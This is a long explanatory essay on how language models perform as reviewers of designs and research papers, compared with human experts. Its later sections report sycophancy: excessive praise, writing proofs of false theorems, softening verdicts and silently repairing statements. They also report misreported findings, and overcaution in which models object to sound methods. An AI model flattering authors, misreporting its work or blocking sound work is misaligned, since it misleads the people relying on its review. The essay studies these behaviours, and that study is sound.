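Suppose a design document gives the lock service's lease as 30 seconds in the text and 60 seconds in a table. A reviewer can find that error by comparing the two.

Finding the paused-client fault takes more knowledge, but only the general knowledge that programs can pause. Anyone who knows this can ask what happens if a client is still paused when its lease expires. A current model has a good chance of asking this, since Kleppmann's post and Hazelcast's documentation describe the same fault. For the same reason, a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model could find a comparable fault in an unfamiliar design.

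Other faults depend on facts the document omits. The fencing-token repair fails if the team's storage product can't compare the numbers, and a reviewer can't tell whether it can if the description doesn't name the product. If the team had agreed on a 10-second lease, the 30 seconds would look as harmless as the five-minute expiry did in Farrag's example.

Missing facts can also make a sound design look faulty. For example, the storage might already check a version number before accepting any write, but this might be documented elsewhere. A reviewer who sees only the lock service would then object to a solved problem. In either case, the model's most useful comment would be a question about what the storage does with a late write.

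### Scoring diagrams and documentation

In *How Reliable Are LLM Evaluations of Microservice Architecture Diagrams?*, Cerqueira asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the diagrams of six open-source systems. Each system consists of microservices, small programs that a team can deploy separately. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, completeness, consistency and level of detail, which Cerqueira divided into 15 checks, each scored from 1 to 4. One check is whether the diagram shows the relevant people and systems outside the architecture. The diagram of Magda, a data catalogue, falls short on this check because it leaves out the end users.

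Software engineers scored the same diagrams. If scores of 3 and 4 count as a pass, the engineers agreed with 73% of the models' passes and considered the rest only fair or poor. Agreement on the full four-point scale was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only two engineers scored each diagram, so the human scores are themselves uncertain.

The models' scores agreed most with the engineers' on completeness and least on clarity. The models passed 97.5% of the completeness checks that the engineers passed, compared with 67.9% of the clarity checks. But on every criterion, the engineers rejected about 24% to 30% of the checks that the models passed. The higher agreement on completeness comes mainly from the models passing what the engineers passed, so it doesn't show that the models were better at noticing gaps.

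Each model received every diagram both as an image and as its source text file. Agreement was somewhat higher for images, but the difference could be due to chance. Engineers found the image-based explanations more useful in 113 comparisons and the text-based ones more useful in 73, and called 67 a tie. For getting comments on a diagram, uploading the image is probably better than uploading the text file.

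All of these scores measure how well a diagram communicates. A clear, complete drawing of the lock service, with every arrow labelled, could pass all 15 checks even if the design still lets client A overwrite client B's change.

The same limit applies to *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026), which examined the documentation of two projects from a German marketplace for municipal software. The paper's tool, running on the older models Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, rated 25 statements from 0 to 4, such as whether the documentation presents and justifies the main design decisions. Two software architects rated the same statements.

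The tool's scores differed from the architects' by an average of 27% for the project with 266 documentation files and 43% for the other, which had 11 text files. If those are percentages of the full scale, the second result is no better than guessing, because two people choosing scores at random would differ by 40% on average. Elberzhager and colleagues conclude that models agree more closely with experts when the documentation is good. Two projects are too few to establish this, though it is plausible. The tool also read each file separately, so it could not connect facts from different files.

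How the team built the marketplace's own quality ratings may be more informative than the scores. They used a language model for almost everything in an early version and found the results hard to reproduce. In the public version, they check most criteria with ordinary programs and use the model for only a handful, such as whether people are rude in a project's issue tracker. They dropped some criteria because judging them would require knowing how a municipality works.

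### Safety arguments

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety or security. Manufacturers submit these cases to regulators. A case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The argument usually forms a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence such as test results at the bottom.

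Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain medication and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The published cases were small, with between 24 and 76 elements each. The researchers turned the diagrams into text and asked for a separate review on each of four criteria from the standard for this notation:

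- **Comprehension:** can a reader follow how the evidence supports each claim?
- **Well-formedness:** does the tree contain structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is each element complete and unambiguous?
- **Criticism and defeat:** does the argument withstand counter-arguments?

The study produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated them all for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. The study had no expert reviews for comparison, so it did not measure the models' detection rate or their agreement with human reviewers.

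The models also graded each safety argument from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors). Their average grades were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed on individual arguments about as often as chance would predict (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). A single model's grade is therefore a very poor guide to the quality of a safety argument.

Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews' faults into six types. All four models sometimes made false statements, overlooked unsupported claims and failed to list every duplicated label. Some also gave generic advice, failed to identify a specific problem or ignored the required format. In the pump's safety case, for example, two claims have the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked support. This was true of the first claim, about giving too much medication, but not of the second, about giving too little.

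The models usually found at least half of the duplicated labels, though a few lines of ordinary code would find them all. Even so, when given step-by-step instructions, three of the four models wrote their most useful reviews about well-formedness.

Reviews of expressive sufficiency were generally less useful, because the models often objected that a supporting document was unclear when they had not received it. An engineer who has the document would have to read and dismiss each objection. None of the cases concerned the safety of a language model, and such safety arguments may be harder to review because there is less agreement on what evidence is enough.

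### Reviews in everyday engineering

Companies already use models to review designs, even without better measurements of their reliability. Hundreds of Fujitsu engineers have taken part in projects with the company's review tool, and DRCY starts automatically when a hardware engineer submits a design for review. A missed error on a circuit board can cause weeks or months of delay and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so even an unreliable second check might pay for itself.

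Neither Fukuda and colleagues nor Farrag compared teams that used a model's reviews with teams that did not. Such a trial would have to count the faults that remained in the finished system and the hours engineers spent on the model's wrong objections. As a smaller step, Farrag suggests recording whether an engineer accepts each finding and whether the resulting change corrects the design.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed 223 developers about the AI tools they wanted for design and planning. Some complained that design reviews catch obvious problems but miss hidden dependencies and ways the system could fail. They wanted a tool that checks a design against its requirements and a catalogue of the company's infrastructure. Such a tool would be hard to provide because it would need access to those documents, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

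## How do models' criticisms compare with those of human experts?

Human reviewers miss most planted errors too. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each altered to contain nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them in between made little difference.

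Those rates are well below the 60% or more that the strongest models reach on planted errors, but the papers and errors were different. A busy human reviewer who has found two good reasons to reject a paper also has little incentive to look for a third. A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers and instructions.

Experts also disagree about whole papers. Kim and colleagues report that in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2014 result as disagreement on about 25% of papers, which is consistent with the first figure because both committees rejected most submissions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and rejects half of the other's choices, an eighth of all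 papers are accepted only by the first committee and another eighth only by the second. At that acceptance rate, committees choosing at random would reject three quarters of each other's choices, so the experts did better than chance, but a paper near the borderline still needed luck to be accepted.

Any comparison between a model and "a human expert" therefore depends heavily on which expert it is.

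### More mistakes, but more important points

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by having their 45 scientists name the best and worst human reviewers of each paper. They compared both with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which ran as agents that could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

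An average hundred findings from each reviewer divide up like this:

| Reviewer | Incorrect or unclear | Correct, but less important or poorly supported | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 8 | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 31 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Lowest-rated human | 21 | 43 | 36 |

The last column is the study's composite score. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human 48.2%, even though GPT-5.2 made nearly twice as many incorrect points. The human scored lower because 44 of their 100 findings were correct but not important enough or not well enough supported, such as a remark about a typo, compared with only 26 of GPT-5.2's. The other two models' small leads over the top-rated human could be due to chance, but all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

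The result depends partly on the study's limit of five findings per paper for models. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models, but it gives them an advantage, because a reviewer who has to choose five points will leave out minor ones such as typos. The study gave every paper equal weight so that long reviews would not dominate, but this doesn't remove the advantage. In total, the top-rated humans received full marks for 544 findings and GPT-5.2 for 259, though both totals count some findings twice because two scientists rated a third of the papers. An author would have learned about twice as much of value from the best human reviewer, but would have had to read more minor remarks to get it.

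GPT-5.2's lead also comes mostly from the ratings of significance, on which two scientists agreed only 60% of the time. Averaging over 82 papers evens out random disagreement but would not remove a bias the scientists shared. For example, the models had to follow each claim with quotations and comments, which may have made their findings look more substantial than a human reviewer's one-line remark on the same problem.

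The scientists also compared the reviews as wholes, which doesn't depend on counting findings. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, roughly level with the best of a paper's reviewers, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%. Each of the other models matched the best human review in about 30% of cases.

All 82 papers eventually appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, so the study can't show whether models recognise faults that should stop a project. Someone with a new design often most needs to know whether it has such a fault.

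### What the scientists complained about

Kim and colleagues also sorted 260 complaints about the models from the scientists' written comments into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the rater explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. In another 46 comments, scientists described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

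In 37 comments, the complaint was that a model had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on future air pollution in China failed to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' limited working memory, because an agent that has read too many files summarises what it has read so far and loses details. This error is at least easy to catch, because the author can search the document for the supposedly missing item.

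Another 24 comments described the models' reviews as vague or long-winded, and 28 were complaints that the three models repeated one another. Nine were about criticisms that relied on evidence that did not exist when the paper was written.

The 132 favourable comments mostly concern work that people find tedious. The scientists praised the models' checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. In a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 noticed that the equation in the text did not match the published algorithm, so a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked whether the two matched. The scientist who rated this finding was impressed and admitted that they rarely read a paper's code because it takes too long.

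### A trial on 22,977 papers

Kim and colleagues' reviews came too late to affect the papers, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used model reviews in the live review process for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled model review and at least two human reviews. The model's review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

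The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations in the evaluation and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check flagged possible problems, such as reviews that revealed the authors' names, for a person to inspect. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system found 64% of planted errors, compared with 43% for a single request.

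The organisers asked authors, reviewers and the senior members who decide on papers to rate individual reviews by marking their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The model reviews scored better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

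Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior members, 46.6% said the model had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the model judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

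Readers of the AAAI system's reviews complained about nitpicking, whereas Kim and colleagues' raters found the models' points more significant than those of human reviewers. The limit of five findings in Kim and colleagues' study probably explains much of the difference. Many readers considered the AAAI reviews too long, and a model that lists every issue it finds will include many trivial ones.

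### Being liked and being right

Few of the people involved in the AAAI trial answered the survey. Authors submitted 575 responses about model reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the 22,977 papers. People with strong feelings about AI, or about a particular review, were probably more likely to respond, and it is hard to say which way this skewed the results.

Another problem is that different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about model reviews. They have more reason to resent a human review, because it comes with a score that can get their paper rejected. If authors are generally harsher than reviewers, human reviews would get lower ratings even if everyone thought the two kinds equally good. Biswas and colleagues analyzed the groups separately and found that authors preferred the model reviews more strongly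 than reviewers and senior members did. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the model reviews as more thorough.

Even a perfectly representative survey would have measured only people's opinions of the reviews. Nobody checked whether the "technical errors" that respondents credited the models with finding were really errors. An author may prefer a detailed, polite objection that is mistaken to a curt one that is correct. Length may also mislead people, since Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging peer reviews were easily swayed by how long the reviews were.

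Their own study avoids the self-selection problem because it assigned the model's help at random. In late 2024, they worked with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, to give reviewers feedback on the reviews they had just written. The system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested ways to make vague remarks more specific, pointed reviewers to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional language. It did not add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

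About half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected as eligible for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those, compared with 9.4% in the group without feedback. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases all came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result applies to people who follow the advice rather than to everyone who receives it. The discussions that followed were also slightly longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

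The study is good evidence that a model can make human reviews clearer and more specific, but it doesn't show that the reviews became more accurate. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback from the system that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The revised question is more precise and no longer rests on a misreading, but the lack of Llama 3 results may not be a weakness in the paper. Thakkar and colleagues also note that the system seldom corrected misunderstandings, because they allowed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

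### Do newer models have better judgement?

The models in these studies all have successors now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested some of the latest models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the round published in November. People graded the output against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met it on any task.

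In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round, in which the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would suspect the setup first.

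The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution when the same model helps write a design and then reviews it. This bias doesn't seem to be universal, since Zubeldia and colleagues saw no sign that their judges favoured reviews by models from the same company. Epoch's tasks mostly involve doing work rather than criticising it, so the scores are only indirect evidence about reviewing. But a reviewer also has to decide which of many observations matter, and the newest models still have difficulty with that.

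Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which a model takes the place of the scientists. One of its measures is the share of the best human findings, those to which both raters gave full marks, that a model also raises. With the limit of five findings, Claude Opus 4.5 raised 38% of them and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39%.

The automatic test is much less useful for judging a model's own findings. It gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's findings, whereas the scientists gave them to about 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The judging model therefore seems to score more leniently than the scientists, and far more so for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a much larger study. In that study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that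 models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and leading models' scores for the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

### What an expert knows besides the errors

Experts contribute largely by judging which faults matter. In the lock service, two clients can overwrite each other's changes. If the shared file is a bank's record of payments, this fault is a reason to stop the project. If it is a temporary copy that another program rebuilds every night, the team may reasonably leave the fault alone. Kleppmann makes a similar distinction between locks that protect data and locks that only prevent duplicate work. A model can explain both cases, but it can only choose between them if someone has told it what the file is for, which a colleague would usually know.

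Models can be taught some of this sense of importance. Evans trained a small open-weight model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their judgements up to 27% better than the leading models did. Its consistency came close to that of human peer reviewers, but they often disagree with each other, so this is a lower standard than it sounds. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings would probably learn the same preference.

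Unwritten knowledge of a field is harder to supply. The rule about what CERN publishes is obvious to anyone who works there, but it may not appear in any of the files a reviewer receives. Engineers have a lot of similar knowledge, such as which suppliers overstate performance in their data sheets, which standard the regulator actually enforces, and which shortcut has failed before. A designer can write some of this into the request, but people often don't think to mention what everyone around them already knows. The reviewer can then raise mistaken objections that sound reasonable to an outsider.

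A human expert is also accountable for the review. An editor knows who wrote it, can ask for an explanation and can stop sending that person papers. In engineering, a named person often has to approve a design and may have to explain that decision after a failure. AAAI kept people accountable by leaving scores and decisions to them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed reviewers who had received a model's feedback during a real review process. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, they also say that such tools should leave responsibility with people.

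Accountability doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more flaws. Godlee and colleagues asked some of their reviewers to sign their reports, and those reviewers found no more of the planted weaknesses than the others did. Accountability helps later, when someone has to decide what to do about an objection and stand by the decision.

### Replacing an expert or adding a model

The best argument for using a model in place of a human expert is that experts are scarce. AAAI needed more than 28,000 people to handle its submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before, and its model reviews cost less than a dollar each. Most technical designs never reach an outside expert, and a small team with nobody to ask would realistically get no review without a model.

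Replacing one of several human reviewers with a model also seems to lose little. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and that a model raised 27.1%. Each human reviewer therefore contributes mostly their own points, and a model adds its own. The authors may even benefit if the model replaces the weakest of three reviewers.

Replacing all the experts with models would lose many of the experts' criticisms. Three models together raised only 46.3% of the human criticisms, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers. They also repeat one another far more than people do. Many of the lost criticisms would be ones that depend on knowing the field, and nobody would be left to notice when the models' objections ignored its customs.

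The case for adding a model to the human reviewers is stronger. No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the models' findings, and the scientists rated 82% of those as correct. They were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the findings that people had also made. Models are good at work that experts tend to skip, such as reading code and checking statistics, so it makes sense to divide the work between them.

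Someone still has to read the extra findings, and roughly one in six from the models in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong or unclear. An expert can dismiss many of these quickly, while a beginner might spend a day on one. Model reviews are therefore most useful to experts, who need them least, at least until models get better at ranking their own objections. Some AAAI respondents also worried that if people come to rely on these reviews, over time fewer of them will learn to review well enough to tell when a model is wrong.

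## Do models approve a flawed design to please its author?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it favours what the user believes or wants to hear over what the evidence supports. In design review, most authors hope to hear that their design works, and many say so when they submit it. A reviewer that only repeated the author's confidence would be useless, even if it could find many faults when reviewing for someone else.

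A model that approves a flawed design may be sycophantic, or it may have missed the fault. To tell which, a tester has to change what the author seems to want while leaving the design alone. If a model points out the paused client when asked neutrally about the lock service, but approves the same service when the request calls it the team's proven design, then the author's opinion has changed the verdict.

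The word "sycophancy" also suggests a motive, which such a test can't establish. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceive the answers. It recommends a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests based only on the model's output.

### Praise, false premises and softened verdicts

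A sycophantic review might praise the author too much, accept a false premise or soften its verdict. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a review can call a lock service elegant and still explain how one client can overwrite another's change.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts praise as excessive when it exceeds what the quality of the user's contribution and their likely ability warrant. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 congratulated an engineer on simple arithmetic. By this measure, 12.0% of that model's responses and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. Such praise was rare on questions with a right answer (0.3% in chemistry and 1.3% in economics for Claude) and common in moral reasoning (41.9%). The study did not test design reviews, which contain both kinds of question. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste.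 Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and less with the researchers (0.45 on average).

A model accepts a false premise when it builds on something untrue in the request. For example, someone might ask for a monitoring plan for the lock service, "which guarantees that only one client can write at a time", when the service doesn't guarantee this. A sycophantic answer supplies the plan without questioning the claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates this from genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is correct. A tester therefore has to know whether a design is sound before calling a model's approval sycophantic.

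In a softened verdict, the model reports the fault but makes it sound less serious than it is. It might approve the lock service and list the paused client among "edge cases to consider". Planted-error tests can easily miss this, because they may give full credit for a mild remark near the end. Much less evidence exists about softened verdicts than about praise or false premises.

### How training could reward agreement

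The usual explanation is that models learn from human ratings to agree with users. After training a model to predict text and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree.

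*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for this. It found sycophancy on four kinds of writing task in all five AI assistants it tested, though those assistants are now long out of date. In existing rating data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

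A well-known case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's explanation was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider such reports consistent with the usual explanation, but point out that they don't show how the bias arises or why training strengthens it. Their paper works this out mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on ratings described above.)

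In an idealised version of this training, the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best compromise is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the reward change the model more. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so they multiply the reward by it.)

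Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with an author's false claim or correct it, and the reward divided by β is 1 higher for agreeing. Agreement then has a weight of 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, while correction keeps its weight of 0.5. The new probability of agreement is 1.36 / 1.86, or about 73%. Halving β doubles that difference to 2 and raises the probability of agreement to about 88%.

Training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. In a standard reward model, if the agreeing answer's reward is 0.1 higher, raters choose it 52.5% of the time. If β is also 0.1, dividing the reward difference by β gives 1, and a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterward.

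The formula also applies when raters favour corrections. If they do so by the same margin, agreement falls from 50% to 27%. The change is small when the model is already nearly certain. With a scaled advantage of 1 for agreeing, a model that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time. Amplification therefore has the most effect on designs the model is unsure about, which are also the ones for which the author most needs an independent opinion.

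Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(reward / β) among the answers the model gave before training. The exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight than the rest, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward.

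They also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

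The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained on ratings was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, but a designer who rates a review of their own design is in that position.

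### Sycophancy before the ratings

If human ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on those ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. One test measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, another whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and a third how far it affirms people and accepts their assumptions when they ask for advice.

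Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every combination, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high before preference training as after it. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.6% to 79.6% during fine-tuning and to 81.8% during preference training. It rose most, to 93.5%, when the developers then trained the model on tasks with checkable answers.

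This is good evidence that the preference stage isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the raters' influence. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so it could have passed on raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence, and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters may not behave like the largest ones. They also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones for all three models.

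*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from three datasets of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

This weakens the common claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but it does not contradict the mathematics, which describes what happens if the reward favours agreement. A developer who wants a less agreeable reviewer would have to examine the example answers as well as the ratings.

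### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics offers a strict test of whether models accept a false premise, because a false statement has no valid proof. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a model to turn them into plausible but false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked and refined them, leaving 501. For example, one original problem asks for every function that satisfies a certain equation. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function satisfies it, when none does.

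The researchers asked eleven models to prove each statement. GPT-5 produced a supposed proof in 28.5% of cases, the lowest rate, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Among the problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. The failures on problems it could solve are better evidence of sycophancy, because in the other cases the model may not have been able to tell that the statement was false.

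Petrov and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of the failures by asking Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each false statement. The model attempted this in 97.7% of cases, which they regard as clear evidence of sycophancy. The result shows that the model attempts whatever proof the user requests, but it could do that without being able to tell which statement is true, so ignorance could still explain some of the failures.

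A model might also accept false statements without having learned to please people. According to *Euston* (2026), a model trained to solve problems learns that it is rewarded only when it produces an answer, so it writes a fluent derivation even when a problem has no solution. This would help explain sycophancy in models whose last stage of training used checkable answers and no human ratings.

Newer models do much better on a related test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which prompts models to try to prove false statements based on recent research papers. Since August 2026, it has used claims that a new paper refutes, such as disproved conjectures. In 168 responses to the August statements, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

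A model that rejected everything would pass this test too. Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true counterparts of 53 false statements, with two attempts at each.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | False statements (106 attempts) | True statements (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the statement | 55 | 2 |
| Admitted that its proof was incomplete | 49 | 34 |
| Claimed a full proof | 2 | 70 |

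The model clearly distinguished true statements from false ones, though nobody checked whether its 70 proofs were valid. All four wrong answers (two proofs of a false statement and two rejections of a true one) concerned the same problem. The model made these errors because it relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper refuted, not because it was trying to please the user.

Other current models are less reliable. BrokenArXiv scores each response out of three points, and a model that always answered that it had no proof would score 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.2% on the August statements and 39.8% on the October ones, so it must often have presented a false proof or silently replaced the statement with one it could prove.

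Such a silent repair earns one point at most, and it would be particularly misleading in engineering. If someone asked a model to document the lock service, the model might describe storage that rejects late writes, although the design has no such rule. The documentation would read well, but it would describe a safer system than the one the team is building.

### Flawed research methods and their corrected twins

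The most direct test of sycophancy in technical review is a medical study, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, August 2026). Furtmann and Gerard wrote ten excerpts from the methods of clinical studies, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a structured review of each of the 20 excerpts. They worded the request in seven ways, including a neutral one, one in which the user was very confident and one that applied pressure from authority. They also stated one of three levels of expertise for the user. Five repetitions of every combination produced 4,200 responses.

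Furtmann and Gerard found that the models called a flawed excerpt sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses (0.14%), all from OpenAI's model. They had expected the models to approve flawed methods, and to do so more often for confident users. In a smaller test through the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps, none of the 40 responses to flawed excerpts gave false reassurance.

The more common mistake was objecting to sound work. Anthropic's model recommended major revision in 14.5% of its responses to the corrected excerpts, and OpenAI's in 48.8%. The gap remained after the researchers removed the excerpts that the models flagged most often. Both companies' models made this mistake considerably more often in the consumer apps than through the developer API.

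The user's stated expertise had no measurable effect on either kind of mistake. Confidence and pressure from authority were associated with more objections to sound excerpts, which is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce. This second result is weak, because the seven wordings together made no significant difference (p = 0.26), and one or two of several comparisons can look significant by chance.

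The 0.14% figure comes from 2,100 responses about only ten flaws, so it shows how consistently the models judged those ten and is much weaker evidence about other flaws. A reviewer that missed a quarter of all such flaws would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. Each flaw was also a major one in a short text. Subtle faults in long documents are harder to find, and even the best reviewers in the planted-error tests missed many of them when no author was pressing for approval.

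Some of the right verdicts may also have rested on the wrong objection. OpenAI's model recommended major revision in nearly half of its responses to sound excerpts, so its rate of false reassurance is probably low partly because it recommends revision readily, and partly because it is skilled at finding flaws.

### Requests that assume the design works

GPT-5 wrote proofs for 28.5% of false theorems in Petrov and colleagues' study, while the models in Furtmann and Gerard's study almost never approved a flawed method. The most likely explanation is that the users asked for different things. Furtmann and Gerard asked for a review, which a model could do by finding a flaw. Petrov and colleagues asked for a proof, so a model that found the flaw had to refuse the task or change it.

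The tests also differ in subject, difficulty and the models used, so comparing the totals can't isolate the effect of the request. Better evidence comes from studies that changed the request and kept the problems the same. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 points. The instruction helped other models less and did not eliminate false proofs.

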